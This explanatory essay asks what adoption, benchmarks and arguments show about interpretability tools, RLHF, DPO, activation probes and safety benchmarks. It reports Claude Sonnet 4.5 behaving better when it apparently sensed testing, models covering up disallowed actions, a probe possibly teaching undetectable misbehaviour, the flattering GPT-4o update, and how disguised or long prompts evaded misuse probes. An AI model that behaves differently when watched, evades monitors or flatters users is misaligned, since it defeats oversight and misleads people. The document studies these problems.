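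For one popular kind of SAE, only 2% of the directions learned from 5 million tokens passed this test. The share rose to 17% with 25 million tokens and 29% with 50 million. Yet the SAEs trained on less data did almost as well as the largest one at reconstruction, and sometimes scored better on interpretability. In one loosely matched pair, the smaller SAE's direction was labeled as relating to medical topics such as cancer, while the other was labeled as relating to mathematical expressions and code. In a closely matched pair, both directions responded to comparisons like "more than".

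The instability may matter less than it first appears to. Ghosh and colleagues describe related work in which the unstable features contributed little to reconstruction, and groups of them covered the same part of the activation space each time. Two SAEs can divide that space into different features and both be useful. But a researcher who claims that a model has a particular feature should check that it appears in more than one SAE.

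### Finding what nobody was looking for

Most of these tests measure how well an SAE captures a known concept. Defenders of SAEs think this misses their main advantage, the ability to reveal things nobody thought to look for. Smith and colleagues were not sure they would have noticed the question marks using only linear probes, though they thought a simpler method might have found them too. Despite their disappointing results, they were enthusiastic about using SAEs to investigate mysterious behaviour in models.

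Anthropic still used SAEs in this way in 2026. The June issue of its *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them a valuable tool for characterising important safety behaviours. Anthropic's researchers typically find a conversation in which a model behaved worryingly, then look at which directions were active. These sometimes point to something more general about the model, such as distress or awareness of being tested. The researchers can then use the directions to search other conversations for the same thing.

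The same article also describes this as unwieldy. Even a short conversation can involve thousands of active directions, many of them about grammar or word choice. Three researchers therefore tried averaging the activations over a whole message before training the SAE. In one example, a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The most active directions in an ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, while the most active one in the new version was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

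Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the two versions on a set of messages and judged the new version's description more complete 77% of the time. But when it had to pick the right message from ten using only the active directions, it succeeded 74% of the time with the new version and 95% with the ordinary one, which often picks up exact words.

The success of SAEs at discovery is harder to measure than their failure at detection. Researchers remember when a direction led them to something important, but they are less likely to record the hours they spent on directions that led nowhere. Controlled evidence is mixed. SAEs were among the tools of the teams that won the first auditing game, but they gave no reliable benefit in some later comparisons. Still, using SAEs for discovery has a big advantage over treating their directions as the model's true features, because researchers can check a lead without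 trusting the SAE. Smith and colleagues did this by looking at their data.

### Why it took so long to find out

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team looked back on its work in 2024. It had adopted SAEs hoping they could make any activation understandable, but in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, it learned little about whether this was realistic.

The team had confirmed that applying SAEs to very large models did not break anything, and had designed versions with lower reconstruction error at the same sparsity. But it did not know how to interpret the improvement, because nobody knew how low the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. Zero would have been ideal, but nobody expected to reach it. The team learned much more once it switched to proxy tasks, such as detecting harmful requests, and doubted that it could have reached a confident conclusion without them.

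Researchers kept improving reconstruction error, which may have made it easy to put off the harder question. Many of them were also working on the same problem with the same measures, so adding more people did not help much.

In a comment on the team's announcement, one critic blamed deference to Chris Olah, a founder of the field who leads interpretability research at Anthropic. The critic accused the community of "genius worship" and said that SAEs and similar work had been dominant for years, and that the outcome was entirely foreseeable. The same critic had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems because of doubts about it.

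There is some evidence that a leading laboratory's reputation helped SAEs spread. About a year after *Towards Monosemanticity* was published, one researcher gave it much of the credit for the rise of SAEs and said that they had significantly shaped the field. People may have assumed, as in an information cascade, that the laboratory had good reasons for its choice. But the same researcher also credited the paper's rigorous preliminary evidence, and people can follow a famous laboratory because its work is good. The free tools are another explanation.

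It is also hard to say that the outcome was foreseeable. Smith and colleagues knew both SAEs and linear probes well, and were still surprised that SAEs lost. The critic deserves some credit for having doubted the whole approach for years, but a general doubt doesn't predict which uses will fail. Deference did not stop researchers from testing SAEs and publishing negative results.

### Returning to neurons

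SAEs are only necessary if a model's neurons are too confusing to study directly, and early evidence suggested that they were. One neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. When Anthropic's researchers rated the neurons of their small language model for interpretability in 2023, the median score was 0 out of 14. In 2026, several teams challenged the premise that neurons are too confusing to study directly.

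In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's neurons describe its activity as sparsely as SAEs do, and used the neurons to trace how the model produces its answers. The idea attracted much more attention in October, when Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published a long essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in one open model, Qwen3-32B, have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

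According to the essay, many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things started by responding to one thing and then extended to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron's final form might think it combined unrelated things at random.

In 2019, Cammarata and Olah found the original evidence for superposition in a real network, a set of connections in an image classifier that seemed to spread a car feature across several unrelated dog neurons. It became the standard example. Cammarata now thinks they misread it, because nothing later in the network recovers the car from those neurons. They never showed another example, and the essay says that, as far as Cammarata knows, nobody else has published one. If that is right, many of the people who built on the idea were relying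 on a single observation.

The 90% figure is preliminary. Cammarata explains that it depends on whether weak activations count and on how broadly one defines a job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one job or several.

Cammarata and four colleagues provided more detailed evidence in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents describe what each neuron does. Given a description, a language model could tell a passage that activates the neuron from a random passage 95% of the time. This test is fairly easy, and is similar to the one on which partly random SAEs did nearly as well as ordinary ones.

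A harder test used the description to simulate a neuron's activity word by word. When the researchers switched off the neuron and substituted the simulation, it undid 73% of the repairable damage. They also found that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

The 92% figure came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, keeping only as many neurons as each model needed to limit the rise in its error to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 38% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But because large models have so many more neurons, the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold. Someone trying to read a large model would therefore have more neurons to read, even if each one were clear. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of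 Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether these findings apply to those companies' private models.

Anthropic published two studies of neurons later in November. Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron contributes to the model's output, as well as what activates it. An active neuron adds a multiple of one fixed direction to the model's running total of activations. To find out what that direction means, they used the Jacobian lens, which the October issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes as a technique for reading the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers.

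A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases. The neuron that produces "John" for both the Gospel and the password cracker doesn't count as one of these, because it adds the same word each time, even though the texts that activate it are unrelated. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which answers another common objection to studying neurons.

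The studies support weaker claims about how useful neurons are. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons could steer a model about as well as trained methods, but that neurons, like SAEs, usually did worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

These results don't prove superposition wrong. A model with mostly understandable neurons could still represent some concepts, perhaps including the ones that matter most for safety, as combinations of many neurons. SAEs are also often applied to the running total of activations passed between layers, which has no neurons of its own. But if neurons work about as well as SAEs for a job, few people will have a reason to train an SAE for it.

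### What the years of uptake established

Widespread use did establish some effect claims. Many teams trained SAEs on many models, including some of the largest, and consistently rebuilt most of the activations from a small number of directions. If this had worked only for Anthropic's researchers or only on tiny models, other users would have noticed immediately. Repeated use also somewhat supports the claim that SAEs can produce useful leads, because users can check those leads.

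The popularity of sparse autoencoders showed very little about whether the directions they find are a model's own features. If the directions were largely arbitrary, users would still have seen low reconstruction errors and sensible labels, the tools would still have been free, and the method would probably have become nearly as popular. The likelihood ratio from its popularity is therefore close to 1 for this claim.

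The popularity of SAEs was also weak evidence that they would be important, partly because researchers could work on them without believing that they would be. Smith and colleagues thought the field's large investment made most sense as a bet on SAEs transforming the rest of interpretability. A researcher may reasonably spend a year on a project with a 10% chance of success if success would be valuable enough. A thousand researchers making the same bet would not be evidence that the chance is higher than 10%.

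The tools that made SAEs popular also made them easier to test. Smith and colleagues, Kantamneni and colleagues, and Chanin all tested SAEs from Gemma Scope, and Korznikov and colleagues trained their controls with a public library. A less popular method with the same flaws might have kept its reputation longer, because fewer people would have been able or motivated to examine it.

The decline of SAEs needs the same scrutiny as their rise. DeepMind's decision to cut back on SAE research was informative because the team had tested SAEs itself and explained its reasons. A researcher who drops SAEs only because DeepMind did, or switches to neurons because of a popular essay, adds no further evidence.

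## What does use by AI companies show about RLHF and internal monitors?

Linear probes beat sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests, and Google has since put probes into Gemini. Most of the leading AI companies have also trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Adopting a technique takes far more effort than citing it, but companies choose techniques for their own purposes, which overlap only partly with those of alignment research.

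### How RLHF works

GPT-3 had learned only to continue text from the internet. In a well-known early use of RLHF, OpenAI trained it to follow instructions and called the result InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three stages of training.

First, a team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This stage used about 13,000 prompts, some from customers and some from the contractors.

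Next, the model produced several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked them. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, training tries to minimise

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the contractor preferred, y_l is the other answer, and r is the reward model's score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference in scores into a predicted probability that the contractor prefers y_w. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, that probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13.

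In the last stage, the model answered about 31,000 more prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted it to increase the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the model at the end of the first stage. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from that earlier model. If training makes an answer ten times as likely, the penalty for that answer is 2.3β.

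This training made the model worse on several standard language tests. OpenAI reduced the damage by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training, predicting ordinary text.

### What the uptake supports

The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. When GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions, they still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable weights) to GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, but it was no less biased.

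To check whether InstructGPT had learned only to please the people who trained it, Ouyang and colleagues also asked contractors who had supplied no training data to judge its outputs. These contractors preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had supplied training data.

Anthropic studied RLHF in the same year, with models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), RLHF made the smaller models worse on standard tests but improved the 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models on nearly all of those tests.

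By 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat had all used RLHF. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) called it the most widely used way to align language models with human preferences. Developers have also varied the method. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, covers several algorithms besides PPO, including one particularly popular for training models to reason.

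AI companies' continued use of RLHF is strong evidence that it makes models more useful and better at following instructions. The companies may have copied one another's decision to try it, but each had to train its own models and could compare them before and after RLHF. Customers would also have noticed if the models had stopped following instructions.

### When raters cannot judge an answer

The same adoption provides very little evidence about whether RLHF keeps models honest when people can't tell if an answer is true. Ouyang and colleagues did not know how to measure honesty, because that requires comparing what the model says with what it believes. Instead, they measured whether its statements were true, and acknowledged that this captures only a small part of honesty.

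A reward model learns which answers people choose, including when they choose badly. The effect can be large, because the penalised objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose that a model is equally likely to give a correct answer or a flattering wrong one, and that raters choose the flattering one 60% of the time. The reward model's loss is lowest when the flattering answer scores log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, points higher. If β = 0.1, the exact solution makes the flattering answer 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as likely as the correct one. The model would then give the flattering answer about 98% of the time, even though raters chose it only 60% of the time. Real training doesn't reach the exact solution, but it pushes in this direction.

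Customers won't complain that an answer is misleading if they can't judge it. A company would therefore probably adopt RLHF whether or not it made models misleading on hard questions, so its adoption is almost no evidence that RLHF keeps models honest on those questions.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that this version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

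OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

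The tests before release had mostly gone well. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and trusted the users' response. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong and changed the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

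The users in the A/B test were adopters in a sense, but their approval was misleading. If people like a flattering model at least as much as a candid one, their approval has a likelihood ratio of 1 or less for the claim that the model is candid, so it doesn't support that claim no matter how many users are in the test.

The training apparently produced what the combined signals rewarded, and the earlier combination had worked better, so the episode doesn't show that RLHF fails to do what developers ask of it. It does show that an experienced company can choose the wrong reward and mistake users' approval for confirmation that it chose well. OpenAI noticed quickly because the flattery was so obvious, and might have taken much longer if the model had become a little more agreeable with each update.

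### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF with PPO takes a lot of computation and is often unstable. Developers have to train more than one model, and the main model has to keep generating new answers during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the model directly on a fixed set of comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

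They started from the exact solution above and rearranged it to give the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + a constant for each prompt

The reward model's loss depends only on the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so the constant cancels. Substituting the rest into that loss gives the DPO loss:

−log σ(β log[π(y_w|x)/π₀(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π₀(y_l|x)])

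At the start of training, π and π₀ are the same model and the loss for every pair is 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss for that pair falls to 0.63 with β = 0.1. Training puts more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly, which Rafailov and colleagues found important for keeping the model from breaking down.

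"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" reported that, in tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as existing methods, including PPO, at controlling the sentiment of text, writing summaries and answering in dialogue. DPO also needed little tuning, and developers could reuse public collections of comparisons instead of paying people to make new ones.

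These advantages matter most to open-model developers and academic researchers, who often have small budgets. Xu and colleagues observed that by 2024 DPO often produced the best results on academic benchmarks, while the most successful products, ChatGPT and Claude, had been trained with PPO.

Many of DPO's users had little evidence about which data to train on. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) examined five datasets common in research papers and on data-sharing websites. It reported that nobody had systematically compared such datasets using the same training. A dataset could therefore become standard without anyone knowing whether another would have worked better.

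### Is DPO as good as PPO?

Xu and colleagues thought that DPO's good benchmark results might be due more to how people had been using PPO than to DPO itself. They first looked for weaknesses in DPO's mathematics. Suppose the original model gives answers A and B half the time each and never gives answer C, and the data contains only one comparison, which ranks A above B. The DPO loss depends only on how likely B is relative to A, so a model that never gives B has the lowest possible loss, even if it gives A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time. PPO would not produce this model, because its penalty rules out answers the original model never gives.

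This extreme case shows what the loss allows, but not what usually happens. In a small artificial experiment with eight possible answers to each prompt, DPO did raise the probability of one answer from 0.11 to 0.23 even though it was missing from the data. PPO's penalty kept answers missing from the data rare.

Xu and colleagues then identified several details that PPO needs to work well, such as processing many examples at once. With these in place, PPO did better than DPO in all their experiments, from dialogue to competitive programming. The result partly reflects the work they put into tuning PPO, which an ordinary user might not do. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) similarly summarises several studies as finding that PPO is generally better at matching human preferences but needs various extra tricks.

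The choice of algorithm may matter less than the data. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) varied the parts of the process separately and got its best results with PPO, but found that the quality of the preference data mattered more than the choice of algorithm. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) puts the improvement in that study at 8% from better data and 2.5% from using PPO instead of DPO. It suggests choosing PPO only when four to eight times as much computing power is available for training. Many developers would reasonably decide that a 2.5% improvement doesn't justify using that much more computing power.

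Li (2026) compared eight algorithms in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, using the same software, data and family of models. The models learned to solve school maths problems, which have right answers, so the test results did not depend on anyone's preferences. The table gives the percentage of problems that some of the models solved. SimPO is a variant of DPO that adjusts for answer length and does not compare the model with its earlier version.

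| Training method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| Imitating good answers | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |
| Reinforcement learning (a relative of PPO) | 58.0% | Not tested |

SimPO was the worst of these methods for the smaller model and the best of those tested on the larger one. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* recommends SimPO to most practitioners, but someone who followed that advice with a small model could have done better by training it to imitate good answers. A method's popularity among people with large models is therefore weak evidence that it will suit someone with a small one, and vice versa. The differences between methods nearly disappeared outside the kind of problem the models had trained on. On general reasoning tests, the smaller models' scores all fell within half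 a percentage point of one another.

Li also compared 20 versions of DPO, training each five times. None did significantly better than the original after a correction for the number of comparisons. The best one scored about four points higher, so a larger experiment might confirm an improvement. But many of these versions came with papers claiming progress, and new ones are easy to make, since adding an algorithm to Li's software requires only a new loss function. The large number of versions is therefore stronger evidence that DPO was easy to build on than that researchers were improving it.

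Convenience probably explains much of DPO's popularity. Developers with small budgets would have chosen it whether it was slightly better than PPO, equally good or slightly worse, so their choice is weak evidence of which is true. Their continued use of DPO is better evidence that it is useful for what it costs, because they could see whether their models improved.

### What companies select for

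A company also has to consider whether a technique will help it sell a product. A technique can please customers without reducing the risk of a catastrophe, and an expensive safeguard against a rare disaster may not please them at all. Commercial uptake would be a reasonable sign of safety if most techniques that improve safety also improved products.

Suppose that companies adopt 80% of the techniques that have commercial value and 5% of those that don't, and pay no attention to whether a technique reduces long-term risk. Suppose also that 50% of the techniques that reduce risk have commercial value, and 40% of the others do. Companies will then adopt 42.5% of the techniques that reduce risk and 35% of the others. The likelihood ratio of adoption is only about 1.2, so a reader who was 20% confident that a technique reduces risk should become 23% confident after learning that companies adopted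 it.

Ouyang and colleagues recognised part of this problem. They wanted to avoid an "alignment tax", a loss of performance on other tasks, because it would give people a reason to use more capable but less aligned models. RLHF succeeded commercially partly because the tax turned out to be small or even negative. A safety technique with a large tax might fail commercially even if it worked well.

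Some critics argue that research on RLHF made AI more dangerous, in which case the method's wide adoption counts against the research. If RLHF made chatbots good enough to sell, it may have attracted investment and sped up AI development before anyone knew how to control more capable systems.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF and worked on InstructGPT, defended the research in a 2023 post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that in the simplest plausible strategies for alignment, people evaluate what an AI system does, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and train it to do things they rate highly. RLHF is a basic version of such a strategy. Christiano expected simple versions to run into trouble, because the consequences of an action can be hard to evaluate and a model might behave well until it has an opportunity to cause serious harm. He also wrote that progress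 on RLHF isn't automatically progress on alignment, and that alignment research should address real alignment problems.

Commenters disagreed about how much difference the research had made. One called ChatGPT by far the most successful AI product to date and thought it could plausibly have led to $10 billion of investment. Another doubted that the world would lack RLHF if alignment researchers had not worked on it. John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist, led the team that built ChatGPT, and this commenter thought he would have done the same thing or something equally good anyway.

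If that is right, the early research deserves less blame for speeding up AI, but also less credit for RLHF's later success. Adoption can't settle the matter, because companies would have adopted a commercially valuable method in either case. Christiano's argument about what the research could lead to is a better argument for it, and does not depend on how many companies use RLHF.

A big advantage of commercial use as evidence is that companies see failures that outsiders miss. They have the model's weights, records of real conversations and enough users for uncommon problems to appear. OpenAI now says that real-world use helps it find subtle problems that its tests miss. A company's report of what went wrong with a technique can therefore be much more informative than its use of the technique. But companies can choose which failures to publish, and OpenAI would have found it hard to keep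 quiet about one that so many users had seen.

### Probes in Gemini

Google DeepMind's work on probes shows that preparing a technique for a product can expose a weakness that research had missed. In the study by Smith and colleagues, a linear probe separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly. But a real user can paste in an entire codebase with a harmful request hidden in it.

Kramár and colleagues tested probes on requests for help with cyberattacks, using activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash. They made long prompts by surrounding each harmful request with code. Similar prompts with harmless requests averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A linear probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt missed 14% of the short attacks and 99% of the long ones, because the harmless code diluted the signal.

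Training on long prompts helped, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Kramár and colleagues therefore looked for a design that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. The probe they selected averages the scores within every run of ten tokens, giving more weight to tokens it has learned to treat as important, and then uses the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks. They tried each design with 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation data.

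The overall comparison of the methods used a weighted error rate that counts false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

| Classifier | Weighted error | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 6.2% | 99% | 48% |
| Selected probe | 2.6% | 3% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the prompt | 2.0% | 6% | 21% |

The selected probe made slightly more weighted errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash but cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Using both seemed to work best, with the probe classifying the clear cases and Flash classifying the other 8% or so. The combination made fewer errors than Flash alone, although the uncertainty was large.

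A second check is useful because attacks are rare. The selected probe caught 91% of short attacks and wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, the probe would catch about 91 attacks in a million requests and raise about 7,000 false alarms, so only about 1.3% of its alarms would be real.

Google says that these findings informed the probes it successfully deployed in Gemini, though those probes may differ from the selected one. Deployment is good evidence that such probes are cheap enough to run and don't annoy too many customers, since Google can measure both. It is weaker evidence that they stop determined attackers, because Google may never find out about an attack that gets past them. The selected probe missed 42% of the disguised attacks, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten each request as part of a story. Kramár and colleagues say that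 their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

A probe that is effective in one product may also need a lot of work before it suits another. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* does not establish whether its probes would work in other deployed systems. They detect one kind of misuse in one model, and extending them to another kind, such as biological weapons, would require new training data, policies and tests. A language model labelled the passages used to train and test the probes, and the tests left out passages it had not labelled, so the probes could score well partly by reproducing that model's mistakes.

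### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic has also used activations to check a model's good behaviour before release. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did very well in misalignment tests in 2025, but it sometimes said it thought it was being tested, so it was unclear whether it would behave as well in real use.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* opens with a case in which Anthropic's researchers found directions that seemed to represent this awareness and steered the model away from them. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%.

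The change was easy to see, so this is good evidence that steering affected the model's behaviour in the tests, but weaker evidence of why. The model may have been behaving well because it detected the test, but steering can also disrupt other processes in the model. The misbehaviour rate in real use could be lower than 8% if steering caused some of the misbehaviour, or higher if the model still partly detected the test.

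Commercial selection is less of a worry here than with RLHF. A tool that reveals hidden misbehaviour makes a company's product look worse, so the company has less reason to use it unless its researchers expect to learn something. Anthropic benefits from a reputation for taking safety seriously, which gives it some reason to publish such results, but a company that wanted only good publicity could have reported just the 0%.

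Anthropic continued to look inside its models before release, as when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders on Claude Opus 4.6.

### Anthropic's production monitors

By December 2026, Anthropic was running production monitors that build on tools for translating activations into text. But Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A company has commercial reasons to describe its safeguards as dependable, so this statement deserves more weight than praise would.

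A company's use of a monitor is limited evidence of how much the monitor catches. A monitor that catches a few problems that other safeguards miss may be worth running, even if it misses most of the problems it is meant to detect. Suppose that other safeguards miss 10% of serious incidents and the monitor catches 30% of those. The share that nobody catches falls from 10% to 7%. That is an improvement, but someone who relied on the monitor alone would miss far more. An outsider who knows only that a company runs a monitor can't tell whether the company relies on it alone or uses it to supplement other safeguards.

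The team's shift to present safety problems should give it many chances to find out where its tools fail. It now has to explain to the public why models misbehave, including why they sometimes try to cover up things they were not allowed to do, and it can check what a tool suggests against other evidence about the incident. The team also wants to predict how training will change a model's alignment, and it can compare those predictions with what happens.

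It will be harder to learn whether the monitors work against a model that tries to evade them. *Monitoring Activations* tested only misuse by people. It also considers using probes during training to track harmful behaviour, and perhaps as a training signal. If a company rewards a model for not triggering a probe, the model may learn to behave better, or it may learn to misbehave in ways the probe doesn't detect. The probe would stop flagging the model in either case, so the company would need another test to tell them apart.

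## How does adoption compare with benchmark wins and theoretical arguments?

Researchers often can't tell from adoption whether a technique works, so they also rely on benchmarks and theoretical arguments. A benchmark score doesn't depend on whether a technique is free, famous or easy to sell, but it supports a claim about safety only if the benchmark measures safety.

### What safety benchmarks measure

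More capable models do better on most tests, so a model's safety score may rise just because the model is more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how often this happens. They took 26 chat models and 12 tests of general ability, such as school maths and commonsense reasoning. After putting the tests on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores on which the models differed most:

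capability score = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + w₁₂b₁₂

Each b is a model's score on one test, and each w is the weight of that test. This single number captured 71% of the variation between the models. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

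| Benchmark | What a high score should mean | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long texts (used in research on supervising very capable AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | The model avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | The model gives answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | The model treats demographic groups equally | 0.33 |
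| Human-written jailbreaks | The model refuses disguised harmful requests | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | The model doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | The model lacks hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so the first four benchmarks in the table track capability at least as closely as a typical capability test does. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks closely follow general capability. They would call it "safetywashing" if a company trained a larger model and presented its higher TruthfulQA score as progress on safety.

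A benchmark whose scores correlate highly with capability can still be useful for testing a technique. If researchers apply the technique to one model and compare its scores before and after, a difference in capability between models can't explain the result. But Ren and colleagues warn that people often ignore rules about how to use a benchmark once it becomes popular. For example, the BBQ benchmark includes some questions whose answers are clear from the text, as a comparison for its ambiguous questions about stereotypes. Scores on the clear questions have a correlation of 0.77 with capability, yet Google DeepMind has reported them as a measure of safety.

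Two years later, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found a similar problem with BBQ's overall accuracy. They tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 48 of which gave usable rankings. BBQ's ranking of the models was closer to the rankings from reasoning tests than to those from other tests of bias. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only result on bias when they release a model.

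Desai and colleagues also found that many pairs of benchmarks with the same label, such as "refusal" or "bias," ranked the models in almost unrelated ways. Sharing a format, such as multiple choice, predicted agreement between benchmarks better than sharing a topic. The disagreement doesn't prove that the benchmarks are bad, because "bias" may be several different things. But someone who knows only that a technique improved "bias scores" doesn't know which of those things it improved.

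A benchmark result can depend on the scoring method, even when the questions and answers are the same. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) collected answers to the prompts from five benchmarks of harmful behaviour and scored them all with each benchmark's method. ForbiddenQuestions' own method rated 97% of the answers to its prompts unsafe, while the other four methods rated between 12% and 45% of the same answers unsafe. The safest and least safe of the 13 models stayed near the ends of the ranking under every method, but one finance model moved by nine places. A small improvement on one of these benchmarks might therefore disappear under another scoring method.

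Benchmark developers often leave such problems unexamined. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models with the help of 29 experts. Only 53% came with evidence that they measured what they were supposed to, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that 68% of the safety benchmarks it surveyed test only a single exchange, so a model could do well on them and still give in to a user who keeps asking.

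### How benchmarks gain authority

A benchmark win is more impressive if the benchmark is well known, but benchmarks also become well known through adoption. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) describes how a company may introduce a benchmark with a new model. If the model becomes popular, other researchers also cite the benchmark, and it can become a standard even if its developers never intended it to be one.

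Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, studied what makes a safety benchmark popular. They examined 31 benchmarks for jailbreaks, false statements by models, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. Benchmarks by prominent researchers received more citations, as did benchmarks with code that ran without changes. Standard measures of code quality had no clear relationship with citations. Runnable code is a sensible reason to choose a benchmark, but it doesn't show that the benchmark measures safety.

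Readers who weigh both a technique's benchmark win and its adoption can easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose the win has a likelihood ratio of 4 and the adoption has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the two are independent, the combined ratio is 12, and a reader who was 20% confident in the technique should become 75% confident. But if people adopted the technique only because of the benchmark win, their adoption adds no evidence, so the ratio stays at 4 and the reader should be 50% confident.

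Adoption by companies may be more independent of public benchmarks than adoption by academics. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks. Those in industry said they based their own safety decisions on attempts to break the model, user logs and user feedback, not on published benchmarks. Some didn't know whether anyone used the benchmarks they had published. Five people can't represent the industry, but if other companies work this way, their adoption choices could contain information that public scores don't. Outsiders would still need to know what the internal tests found.

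### A score of 0.97

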